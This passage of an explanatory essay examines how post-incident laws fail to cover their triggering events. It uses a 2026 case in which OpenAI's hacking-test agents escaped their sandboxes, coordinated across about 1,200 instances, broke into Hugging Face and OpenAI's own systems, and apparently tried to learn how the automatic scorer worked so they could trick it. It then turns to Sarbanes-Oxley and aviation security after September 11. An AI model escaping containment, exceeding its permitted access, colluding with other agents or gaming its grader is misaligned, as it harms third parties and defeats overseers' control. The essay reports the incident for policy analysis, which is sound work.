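# Laws prompted by AI incidents: why their definitions miss the incident, and how to draft them

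## What it means for a law to miss its incident

Legislatures write much of their safety and financial regulation after something has gone wrong, such as a company's collapse, a hijacking or a medicine that injures children. The event that legislators cite as the reason for a new law is its triggering incident. Some of these laws would not have covered their own triggering incident, because they exclude the kind of company involved, set a threshold for harm that the incident did not reach, or impose duties unrelated to the cause of the failure. Critics have made this complaint about American laws on accounting, aviation and banking, and more recently about laws and bills on artificial intelligence.

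Checking the complaint requires the text of the law and a reliable account of the incident. The account is usually harder to get. One of the fullest accounts of an AI incident covers a break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026, because both companies involved and an outside investigator published their findings.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents (models that use a computer to work through long tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to produce a working attack on it, which it proves by retrieving a string of data called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it ran the test without the filters that stop its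 public models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck got around the controls that kept them offline and looked for help on other companies' systems.

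The dates below come from that summary and the technical report OpenAI published with it on August 26. The description of Hugging Face's steps comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI staff to ExploitGym agents misusing an internal service. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They take it offline. |
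| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again by a new route. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 13–19 | Agents turn on OpenAI's own research network and gain administrator access to a cluster there. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, having contained the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it. It does not know whose model was responsible. |
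| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. OpenAI's monitoring did produce an alert, but only six days after the intrusion had ended and three days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI had seen trouble in the same test on June 27 and July 5, and it later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

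Accounts differ slightly on when the attack began. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) puts the start at July 9. OpenAI says the agents were online from July 8 and inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11. The outside investigators also date the start of the attack to July 11.

Those investigators were two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the agents were after the test's solutions. METR concluded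 that the attack was mainly meant to help the agents learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many already had a way to produce the flags, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had got them. The scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the period under study, June 26 to July 13, and could redact non-public information. METR did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its response. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they called often unreliable, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. The broad numbers are probably sound, but the finding about motive deserves somewhat more caution because it rests on reading the written reasoning of the agents under study.

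Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. No published account mentions an injury.

### Three kinds of miss

A law can fail to fit an incident like this in three ways.

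- A *scope miss*: the law's definitions would not have covered the triggering incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported one, on its reading of the state's statute: OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.
- A *cause miss*: the law covers those involved but regulates something that did not cause the incident. A rule that OpenAI must label AI-generated text would bind the right company and have nothing to do with Hugging Face.
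- A *later miss*: the law covers the triggering incident but not the next one of the same kind.

To find out which, if any, has occurred, one can put the facts of the incident to the statute's definitions, one question at a time:

1. Who? Does the law place duties on the company or person whose conduct led to the incident? (A company or person with such duties is a covered entity.)
2. Which system? Does the technology involved meet the law's definition?
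3. At what stage? Does the law apply to testing, to internal use, or only after release?
4. What harm? Does the damage that occurred count under the law?
5. What remedy? If everyone had obeyed the law, would it have prevented, shortened or exposed the incident?

A "no" to any of the first four questions is a scope miss, since a statute's conditions normally all have to hold at once. Each added condition is another way to miss, so scope misses are easier to produce than one might expect. If a drafter with no particular incident in mind has an 80% chance of getting each condition right, independently of the others, all four will be right only about 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). The 80% is invented, and real conditions are not independent, but the chance of a miss still grows with each condition. A "no" to the fifth question alone is a cause miss. To look for a later miss, one asks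 all five questions again about a different incident.

A law can miss an incident because of whom it covers. In this case, OpenAI built the models, ran the test and owned the computers on which the agents started. No customer was involved, and no employee told the agents to attack anyone. A law on developers of large models would therefore cover OpenAI, but a law on people who misuse AI would cover no one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would likely be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. But that offense depends on a person's intent, which this case lacks.

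Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, put Sol's share at roughly 5% in a short summary of the investigation. A law that covered only products on the market would therefore miss about 95% of the activity. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would work better, because OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to Sol, so both models would probably fall on the same side of it.

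A law can miss an incident because it applies only at a later stage of a model's development. The agents here were in an internal test. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) quote Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, who said that most existing AI regulation does not cover use inside the companies that build the models. They also report that Sol became widely available on July 9, the day after its agents began the test run and two days before the attack on Hugging Face. A law that applies to a model on release might therefore have covered Sol by the time of the break-in, but would never have covered the prototype that did most of the damage. This suggests that release is a poor trigger for laws meant to cover this kind of accident.

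Definitions of an AI incident differ widely in what harm they require. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts events in which AI systems caused or very nearly caused real-world harm, and other collections also include near misses or potential harm. Recent regulation tends to use narrower categories tied to particular harms. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face easily counts under the broad definitions, because the company lost control of its credentials and had to rebuild machines. It would not count under a statute that covers only death, injury or catastrophe. The June 27 alert, two weeks before the break-in, counts only if near misses do.

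*What remedy.* A government order to shut the model down would have come too late to help Hugging Face, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whose model was responsible until July 20, a week after the attack had ended. By then OpenAI was stopping the tests itself. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of its discovery on July 5, the deadline would have been July 8, the day the agents got back online. A fifteen-day deadline would have fallen on July 20. Even the three-day deadline helps only if the agency that receives the report can act on it within a day or two. A duty to keep a test stopped until the hole is closed fits the facts better, since OpenAI restarted two days after it found that agents had taken over one of its services. But OpenAI thought it had closed the hole, and the agents then used a different flaw, so somebody other than the company would need to judge when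 the repair is good enough.

It is harder to test whether a law will miss later incidents, because that requires guessing what the next one will look like. The Hugging Face case offers some help because similar incidents occurred. A bill covering an AI model that breaks into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test would fit the Hugging Face incident exactly. It would not cover the events of May, when agents in ordinary training runs left notes for each other and reached the internet; an early attempt grew out of a spreadsheet exercise. It would also not cover the attack of July 13–19, whose victim was OpenAI itself. KQED described another OpenAI model that left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. There may be many more. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported the state's allegation that OpenAI officials had admitted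 to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

An event that falls outside one statute's scope may still be covered by other laws. California brought that suit in November under its general law against unfair business practices and, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, under the old doctrine of public nuisance. Neither depends on a definition of an AI model. It is uncertain how a court will apply them, and a lawsuit filed four months later does not replace a report within days.

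### Why crises produce laws that miss

Legislators responding to an incident can write definitions that leave it out. Political scientists have a fairly good explanation for this, though they developed it to explain why laws pass at all.

John Kingdon set out the best-known account of policy windows in 1984. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it, problems, policy proposals and politics develop in three separate streams, and advocates get a chance to join them when a "policy window" occasionally opens, often briefly. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied focusing events, which are one thing that opens these windows. A focusing event is a sudden calamity that draws citizens' and policymakers' attention to a problem and leads them to press for solutions. His cases were earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Focusing events do not work the same way at all times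 or in every field, as *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes, so a disaster does not always lead to a law.

Three features of this process can each produce a miss, and they lead one to expect different things.

The window for passing a law after an incident is short. According to a Commons Library summary of Kingdon, it closes when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, key people leave, or no single alternative emerges. Sponsors therefore have reason to move a bill while attention lasts and put off corrections. If this matters, laws passed within weeks should miss their incidents more often than laws that took years, and bills that don't pass quickly should tend to stall. Calls for regulation came fast in July. By the day after OpenAI's disclosure, the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) had quoted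 a congressman's demand for mandatory testing and incident disclosure. Two days after the disclosure, two House members announced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill on emergency shutdown. In late November, its sponsor still hoped to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This is only weak evidence of a closing window, since many bills take four months or much longer for other reasons.

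Proposals also exist before the event. Kingdon wrote, in describing the "garbage can" model of organizations, that people generate and debate solutions out of self-interest, not because a particular problem calls for them (the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces the passage). When a disaster happens, advocates attach their existing proposal to it. Birkland described this more kindly in a 2018 paper, saying that the event helps advocates argue more effectively for a change. Either way, one would expect scope misses and cause misses, because the drafters had a different problem in mind. The legal scholar Roberta Romano made this charge against the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that followed the collapse of Enron.

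One can check this explanation by comparing the date of the draft with the date of the incident. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* did so for the AI Kill Switch Act. The posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, and the sponsors cited the break-in only when they announced the bill on July 23. An early date means that nobody fitted the draft to this incident, so any fit is partly luck. It does not prove a miss, because a drafter who has thought for a year about models escaping control may write a better definition than one who has read about a single case for two days.

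Finally, the evidence comes late. Anyone drafting a law on July 23 had OpenAI's first statement, which called the more capable of the two models a "pre-release model" and said the company's own team had found the activity. On July 28 OpenAI added that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The public learned only on August 26 that staff had looked into the same test on June 27 and let it continue, and that agents had taken over an internal service before the tests resumed. A sponsor working from the July account would naturally have focused on containing models or switching them off, but the August account gives at least as much reason to regulate how a company handles the first alarm.

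When the problem is late evidence, we would expect both cause misses and later misses, because a drafter who knows one vivid account tends to copy its details into the definitions. Laws written after the event may therefore fit the incident too closely, while laws made from old proposals may not fit it closely enough.

### Laws that miss and still do good

Whether a law would have covered the incident that prompted it is a separate question from whether the law is good. American drug regulation shows the difference.

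Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. Women who took it early in pregnancy gave birth to children with severe defects, most visibly of the limbs. Estimates usually put the number of children at 10,000 or more. The United States largely avoided this harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety, and the agency had still not approved the drug when its dangers became known. The company had, however, given samples to more than a thousand doctors for trial use. Newspapers reported the story in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed the Drug Amendments of 1962.

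Their main new requirement was that manufacturers show, with substantial evidence from well-controlled studies, that a new drug had the effect they claimed. A 1938 law already required them to show that new drugs were safe. Thalidomide was dangerous, but it worked well as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it from anyone. On the five questions, the effectiveness rule passes the first four and fails the last, which makes it a cause miss. Its origin also matches Kingdon's account. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry's prices and claims since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until the thalidomide disaster revived it.

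Other parts of the same statute came closer to addressing the incident. Drugs now needed the FDA's approval, whereas previously an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. With some exceptions, doctors running trials also had to obtain their patients' consent, which bears directly on the women who had received thalidomide samples without knowing the drug was experimental. A statute's best-known provision can miss the incident while a minor one addresses it, so it is best to ask the five questions of each provision separately.

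The effectiveness rule addressed a real problem, though a different one from the problem thalidomide exposed. When outside experts reviewed the drugs the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962, the review eventually classed about a thousand of some 3,400 products as not effective. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rule had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Others attributed part of the decline to different causes. People have long debated the rule's effects without needing to refer to thalidomide.

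A law that misses its incident still uses up public attention. If people believe the law has dealt with the incident, the chance to legislate passes, while the original hazard may remain. In 1962 that mattered less than it might have, because the law already required drugs to be safe and a stubborn reviewer had enforced that requirement. The AI bills of July 2026 had no similar protection behind them. As Kahn and Forlini wrote that week, most governments had so far declined to set mandatory rules on how AI companies must guard against losing control of their agents.

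## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron and WorldCom

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is an American law that governs how public companies (those whose shares anyone can buy) report their finances and how outside accountants check those reports. Congress passed it after accounting frauds brought down two large companies, Enron and WorldCom. It is one of the most closely studied post-scandal laws, but scholars still disagree about how well it fits the scandals that prompted it.

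### What failed

Enron was an energy trader in Houston. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up and ran partnerships that did business with Enron. Enron used them to keep debt off its balance sheet and to record profits on deals that no independent buyer had agreed to. Its code of conduct prohibited this conflict of interest, but the board waived the code so that Fastow could go ahead. In late 2001 Enron corrected several years of accounts. Its lenders and investors withdrew, and it filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

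WorldCom, a telephone company, committed a simpler fraud. Managers recorded everyday costs, mainly fees for using other companies' lines, as long-term investments. This spread the costs over many years, so the company reported profits it had not made. Its internal auditors found the false entries and reported them to the chair of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts. The news broke on June 26, 2002, and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July.

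Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts of both Enron and WorldCom. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Auditors at the time answered to state licensing boards and to a part-time oversight board that the big firms dominated. A law aimed at these failures would deal with hidden transactions, managers who override the rules, and auditors who allow it.

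### From Enron to the signing

The House of Representatives passed a bill 334 to 90 on April 24, 2002, after one day of debate. The bill would have created a regulator for auditors and left most of the regulator's design to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock markets.

The Senate moved more slowly. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, Paul Sarbanes, a Democrat, chaired its Banking Committee only because a Republican senator had left his party in 2001 and given the Democrats a majority. Sarbanes needed until the end of May to write a bill that the committee's Democrats would accept, and several more weeks to win over Michael Enzi, a Republican and the only certified public accountant in the Senate. The committee then approved the bill by 17 votes to 4. The majority leader still hoped at best for a vote after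 the August recess, and opponents thought that the pressure for reform after Enron had faded.

That changed after the WorldCom news. The Senate took up the bill on July 8 and passed it a week later. On July 23 the stock market reached the low point of a fall of more than a third over the year. The next day, House and Senate negotiators agreed to a text almost identical to the Senate's. Both chambers passed it on July 25 with three votes against in total, and President George W. Bush signed it on July 30, 34 days after the WorldCom news.

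The bill had cleared committee before anyone outside WorldCom knew of the fraud, so any match between that text and WorldCom is partly luck, as with the AI Kill Switch Act and Hugging Face. Congress later added mainly criminal penalties and a ban on loans to executives.

### Romano's argument

The best-known case against the act is Romano's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She concentrated on four provisions that tell companies how to govern themselves: the rules on audit committees, auditors' non-audit services, loans to executives, and officers' certification of the accounts. She argued that advocates had wanted most of these rules for years and offered them as remedies for Enron, although the rules had little or nothing to do with its collapse. She also argued that existing research gave no reason to expect the rules to work.

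Romano's history supports the charge that the Act recycled earlier proposals. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman under President Clinton, had tried to stop accounting firms from selling other services to the companies they audited, but in 2000 he had to settle for a narrower rule. Two years later, Senate Democrats relied heavily on Levitt and his former chief accountant in drafting the bill. Their committee heard 39 witnesses, none of them from business groups. The main evening news programs ran 471 stories about corporate scandals between January and July 2002, up from 52 in the same months of 2001. This is close to the process Kingdon described, and Romano cites his work.

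However, the two parts of Romano's complaint need different evidence. She tested whether the rules improve companies' reporting or performance in general, and wrote that her article would not analyze the mismatch between the provisions and Enron's failure. Her results therefore don't show whether any of the rules would have stopped Fastow.

### The four provisions she criticized

The act covers everyone involved, since Enron and WorldCom were public companies and Andersen audited public companies. Its main duties apply at all times, with no minimum amount of harm required. The first four of the five questions therefore raise no problems. The fifth is whether each provision would have prevented, shortened or exposed the frauds.

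*Audit committees.* Section 301 requires every member of the audit committee to be independent, which rules out anyone who takes consulting fees from the company. The stock exchanges had already adopted a requirement for fully independent committees in 1999. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that 86% of Enron's directors were independent and that a business magazine had ranked its board among the country's five best. Holcomb, who taught business ethics at the University of Denver, noted that some people considered the board a model. The rule would have changed only one detail at Enron, which paid an audit committee member, the British politician John Wakeham, a consulting fee on top of his pay as a director. It is hard to believe that banning this fee would have prevented Enron's collapse.

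Romano collected sixteen studies of independent audit committees. In ten, full independence made no difference to performance or to accounting misconduct, and one gave inconsistent results. Five reported an improvement, but she considered three unreliable. A few studies suggested that having a financial expert on the committee matters more than independence, but the act only requires companies to disclose whether they have one.

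Coates and Srinivasan (2014) later reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* and concluded, unlike Romano, that most research links more independent audit committees with better reporting. They and Romano cite the same 2002 study by April Klein for opposite conclusions. Klein found fewer signs of manipulated earnings at companies where most of the committee was independent, but no significant link for committees that were entirely independent. Romano's reading is the relevant one here because Congress required full independence. Section 301 also gave audit committees the power to hire and pay the auditor, which boards had been free to leave to managers. That change bears more directly on Andersen's failure, though Coates and Srinivasan found no direct evidence that the act's committee rules had improved reporting.

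Section 201 prohibits accounting firms from selling certain services, such as designing financial computer systems, to companies they audit. The worry was that an auditor earning large consulting fees, like the $27 million Andersen received from Enron, would be reluctant to challenge the client. But Andersen's $25 million audit fee also gave it a reason to keep Enron happy, and the ban does not apply to audit fees.

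Here Romano had the most evidence, 25 studies:

| Finding on auditors' other services | Studies |
|---|---|
| No connection with the quality of the audit | 15 |
| No connection where the auditor was one of the five largest firms | 1 |
| Better audits | 3 |
| Worse audits | 5 |
| Worse audits in only one of several versions of the analysis | 1 |

The leading study among the five that found harm did not hold up when other researchers refined its method. In 2000, an expert panel also reviewed 126 audits in depth. In 37 of them the auditor also sold the client services other than tax work, and the panel found none in which this had damaged the audit. Levitt's SEC answered such objections that year by saying that "[s]tudies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear." Coates and Srinivasan agree with Romano that accounting research offers little evidence of harm, though four of the five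 studies they name were already among her 25. They add that the ban now makes the question hard to study.

*Loans to executives.* Section 402 bans most company loans to directors and top officers. The House bill and the Senate committee's bill had only required companies to disclose such loans. On July 9 President Bush called on company boards to stop making them, and three days later the Senate accepted a ban without discussion or a recorded vote. Nobody had recently been campaigning for a ban, so this provision was not a recycled proposal. Romano found one study of such loans, which researchers began only after the scandals. Most of the loans helped executives buy shares in their own companies, and on average a loan large enough to buy 100 shares left the executive owning eight more shares.

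Loans featured in both scandals. WorldCom lent its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, about $400 million, largely to cover debts secured on his WorldCom shares. Without this money Ebbers would probably have had to sell shares, which might have alerted investors. But the finance department produced the false accounts, and these did not depend on the loans.

Section 302 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer certify that the accounts contain no material misstatement and that they have evaluated the company's controls. A separate section adds criminal penalties. Officers already had to sign the annual report, and the law already punished them for knowingly filing a false one. Certification makes it harder for them to claim ignorance, as both Ebbers and Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, did. It would not have stopped Fastow, who knew what was false and could have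 signed anyway.

Romano found two studies of a June 2002 SEC order that had already required the largest companies to certify their financial reports. One found no effect on share prices, and the other found that early certification gave investors new and welcome information about banks. She drew no firm conclusion, and later studies have also had mixed results.

### The provisions she set aside

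Romano excluded two parts of the act from her critique because they did not intrude on company governance, which American states traditionally regulate. Both address the causes of the frauds more directly than the provisions she criticized do. One required the SEC to mandate more disclosure of off-balance-sheet transactions, which Enron had used to hide its debts.

The other created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It registers the firms that audit public companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can punish them. The SEC appoints its five members, no more than two of whom may be accountants. The failure Enron and WorldCom most clearly shared was that no outsider effectively checked their auditor's work, and inspection addresses that. Nobody can know whether inspectors at Andersen would have chosen the files that revealed the problems.

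The evidence on the board is fairly good. Coates and Srinivasan report a study by DeFond and Lennox of 1,233 small audit firms, about half of which stopped auditing public companies after the act. The firms that left had done poorer work than those that stayed, and their former clients got better audits afterwards. But companies did not tend to drop auditors that received bad inspection reports.

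Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, exposed in 2008, involved false accounts and a negligent auditor, as Enron's had. But his brokerage was private, a kind of company that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's inspections did not reach, and its tiny audit firm had not registered with the board. Congress gave the board authority over brokers' auditors in 2010. Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, told a House subcommittee that no such scheme had since grown to Madoff's size. Frauds that large are rare, so fifteen years without one is weak evidence that the change worked.

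Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, used short-term transactions around the end of each reporting period to look smaller and less indebted than it was. A court-appointed examiner found that its auditor, Ernst & Young, knew of this and did not question it. The case closely resembles Enron, but the act already applied in full to both Lehman and its auditor, so it failed for some reason other than a definition that was too narrow.

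### The replies

Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that Congress had rushed because it feared voters, and that the drafting was uneven, but considered the act an improvement on what came before. Brown attributed the ferocity of the criticism to the critics' view of the company as a web of contracts that the parties should be free to arrange, and to their belief that competition among the states improves company law. A federal mandate conflicts with both ideas. This may well explain why scholars attacked so quickly, though it does not rebut Romano's studies. Brown's more useful point is that in 2006 nobody yet had definitive data on whether some provisions cost more than they were worth, which should have restrained both sides.

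Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, disputed the claim that Congress had done substantial harm by legislating in haste. Romano's own history gives them a good argument. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in 1977, and the SEC had worked on auditor independence in 1999 and 2000. If the proposals were as old as she says, they had received far more scrutiny than one week in the Senate allowed. Romano shows that most of them were old, but that does not settle whether they had gone unenacted because they were bad or because the industry they would regulate kept defeating them.

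Averages can also mislead when used to judge a law against rare disasters. Most of the studies compared ordinary companies on subtle measures of accounting quality. A fraud like Enron's would be one company among hundreds in such a sample, so a rule could matter in that case without moving the average. This argument has limits, because it could defend almost any rule. Still, the 19 studies out of 25 are better evidence that selling other services is usually harmless than that it was harmless at Andersen.

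Coates and Srinivasan found that financial reporting improved after 2002. Companies showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings, and corrections of past accounts rose at first and then fell sharply. Auditors were the first to detect 6% of large frauds before the act and 24% after it. Coates and Srinivasan also tested the fear that the act would take company law away from the states. Of 1,293 Delaware court decisions between 2002 and 2012, fifteen mentioned the act and none held directors liable for breaching it.

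They could not establish that the act caused the improvement, because it applied to every large public company at once, leaving no comparable group without it, and the stock exchanges changed their own rules at the same time. They called research on the act's net effect inconclusive. This conclusion is much less critical than Romano's verdict, but it does not vindicate the act.

### Section 404 and small companies

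Most later disputes have been over section 404, which Romano mentioned only in passing. It requires managers to report on the company's internal controls, the routines that prevent theft and false entries, and requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on them. A 1977 law already required companies to have controls. Section 404 added no new ones, and it lets a company keep a weak system if it discloses the weakness.

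Section 404 fits WorldCom well, because staff entered billions of dollars in the books without proper support, and a competent test of controls should have found those entries. It fits Enron less well, because Enron had a rule against Fastow's partnerships and the board itself waived that rule.

Section 404 reports have warned investors less often than the section's supporters hoped. Only 32.4% of the companies that later made serious corrections to their accounts had reported a weakness beforehand. Companies that had reported one were also more likely to be sued and to lose their managers after the correction, since managers who had reported nothing could more plausibly claim they hadn't known. Coates and Srinivasan, who report both findings, suggest that the rule may be too mild.

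Small companies' more immediate complaint was the cost. The best estimate comes from a 2010 study by Peter Iliev, which Coates and Srinivasan describe. The SEC had postponed section 404 for companies worth less than $75 million, so Iliev compared companies just above and just below that line, which should have been alike apart from the rule. Complying in 2004 raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company worth some $135 million, which is roughly 0.4% of its market value. Iliev also found more cautious accounting above the line, which is a benefit. But share prices of the postponed companies rose when the SEC extended the delay, so investors apparently thought the rule would cost these companies more than it was worth.

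The first year was the most expensive, and surveys found that large companies' costs had fallen by 15% to 40% by the second. In 2007 the audit board let auditors concentrate on the main risks, and costs fell by about another quarter. By 2012, companies worth under $10 billion were paying their auditors an average of about $350,000 for this work. The SEC's estimate of $91,000 covered only the company's own work, and the SEC had said that it could not estimate the auditors' charges. That exclusion weakens critics' claim that the SEC underestimated the cost by a factor of 48.

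The SEC extended the delay for small companies several times, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted them from the auditor's opinion. A 2012 law gave most newly public companies up to five years before they needed the opinion, and in 2020 the SEC exempted more companies, over the objections of many investors. Some companies held their market value below $75 million to stay exempt.

The exemption for small companies would not have covered Enron or WorldCom, which were far above every limit, but it could let a later fraud go unnoticed. Companies that left the stock market after 2002 to avoid its reporting rules tended to be small and to have weak accounting, which suggests that fraud may be more likely among the companies the exemption protects. Those frauds would involve smaller sums, though, and half a million dollars a year is a lot for a small company to pay for a check that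 often gives no warning.

Testifying in 2025, Coates argued that compliance costs had since grown no faster than inflation. Coates also cited a 2013 government survey in which 80% of companies said the auditor's opinion had improved their controls. Coates and Srinivasan had reported that only 30% of companies in that survey thought the opinion raised investors' confidence in them.

### Verdict by provision

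No provision is a scope miss. On the remaining question of remedy they differ widely, and some fit one fraud better than the other.

| Provision | Enron | WorldCom |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit committees | Cause miss | Cause miss |
| Limits on auditors' other services | Probable cause miss | Probable cause miss |
| Ban on loans to executives | Cause miss | Cause miss, though the loans helped hide Ebbers's position |
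| Officer certification | Weak hit | Weak hit |
| Section 404 on internal controls | Weak hit | Hit |
| Disclosure of off-balance-sheet transactions | Hit | Not relevant |
| Regulator for auditors | Hit, with a later miss (Madoff) | Hit |

Romano was largely right about the four provisions she chose, but she chose the ones that fit the scandals worst. She proposed making them optional and requiring periodic review of laws passed in a crisis. She also counted the senators who spoke on each subject in July 2002. Twenty-one spoke on the auditors' regulator, nine on certification, eight on audit committees and six on loans, which suggests that the provisions senators discussed least were also the least relevant to the scandals. The limits on auditors' other services are an exception. Twenty-one senators spoke on those too, perhaps because they were largely repeating the argument of 2000.

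## Aviation security rules after September 11

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two of them into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, near Washington. The fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. On November 19, President Bush signed the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001), which transferred airport screening from the airlines to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

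Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the act covered the incident that prompted it, including every airline, airport and type of aircraft in the plot. But its provisions vary widely in how closely they match what the hijackers did, and some of the best-known provisions are among the poorest matches.

### How the hijackers got through

*We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, gives the fullest account of the four flights. When the hijackers checked in, a computer program that airlines used to spot risky passengers selected eight of them, and an airline agent selected two more who seemed suspicious. Selection affected only their checked bags, which the airline searched for explosives or held back until the owner had boarded, so it did not stop any of the hijackers from boarding.

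The hijackers walked through checkpoint metal detectors set to react to about as much metal as a small handgun contains. At Dulles airport, two of them set off two detectors each. A screener checked them with a hand wand and let them go without finding out what had caused the alarms. The hijackers' known weapons were knives, an irritant spray and, on one plane, box cutters. The 9/11 Commission (2004) noted that the airlines' checkpoint guide explicitly allowed blades under four inches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated security as well as safety, had helped write the guide. Screeners who found small knives usually gave them back.

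Once in the air, the hijackers stabbed crew members, forced passengers to the back and, on three of the planes, claimed to have a bomb, which was probably fake. One hijacker on each plane had trained as a pilot and took the controls. Nobody knows exactly how they got into the cockpits. FAA rules already required crews to keep the cockpit door locked in flight, but crews did not always do so. The hijackers may also have attacked flight attendants to get a key or to draw the pilots out.

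Before September 11, airline crews learned in FAA-approved training to cooperate with hijackers, land the plane and leave the rest to the police. Decades of experience supported this, because most hijackers had wanted asylum or the release of prisoners. The fourth plane, United 93, took off more than 25 minutes late. Its passengers phoned their families, learned about the World Trade Center and attacked the hijackers at 9:57, little more than an hour after the first crash. The hijackers' greatest advantage was that everyone on board expected to survive by cooperating, and they lost it before Congress could act.

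### What Congress ordered

Before the attacks, the FAA had worried more about bombs than about hijackers. No one had hijacked an airliner inside the United States for a decade, and a 1997 report by Vice President Al Gore's presidential commission had focused on explosives without discussing suicide hijackings. So several measures against bombs were ready when Congress responded to the attacks.

| Measure | Deadline | Before the attack |
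|---|---|---|
| Federal employees screen passengers | November 19, 2002 | Airlines hired private contractors |
| Some form of check on every checked bag | January 18, 2002 | Airlines checked about 5% of bags |
| Explosives-detection machines for all checked bags | December 31, 2002 | Some airports had machines, for selected passengers' bags |
| Stronger, locked cockpit doors | "As soon as possible"; the FAA later chose April 9, 2003 | Proposals in early 2001, not adopted |
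| Air marshals on high-risk flights | None | 33 marshals, working on international flights |
| New hijacking training for crews | In steps, about 11 months in all | Training in cooperation |

The House and Senate disagreed mainly about who should employ the airport screeners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, the House bill would have let contractors do the work under uniformed federal supervision. The final act required federal employees, with a trial of private screeners at up to five airports.

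The act also let TSA issue urgent rules without public notice, a comment period or the usual cost-benefit analysis, subject to review by a board of senior officials. The FAA could likewise require the new cockpit doors without following the normal procedure.

### Federal screeners

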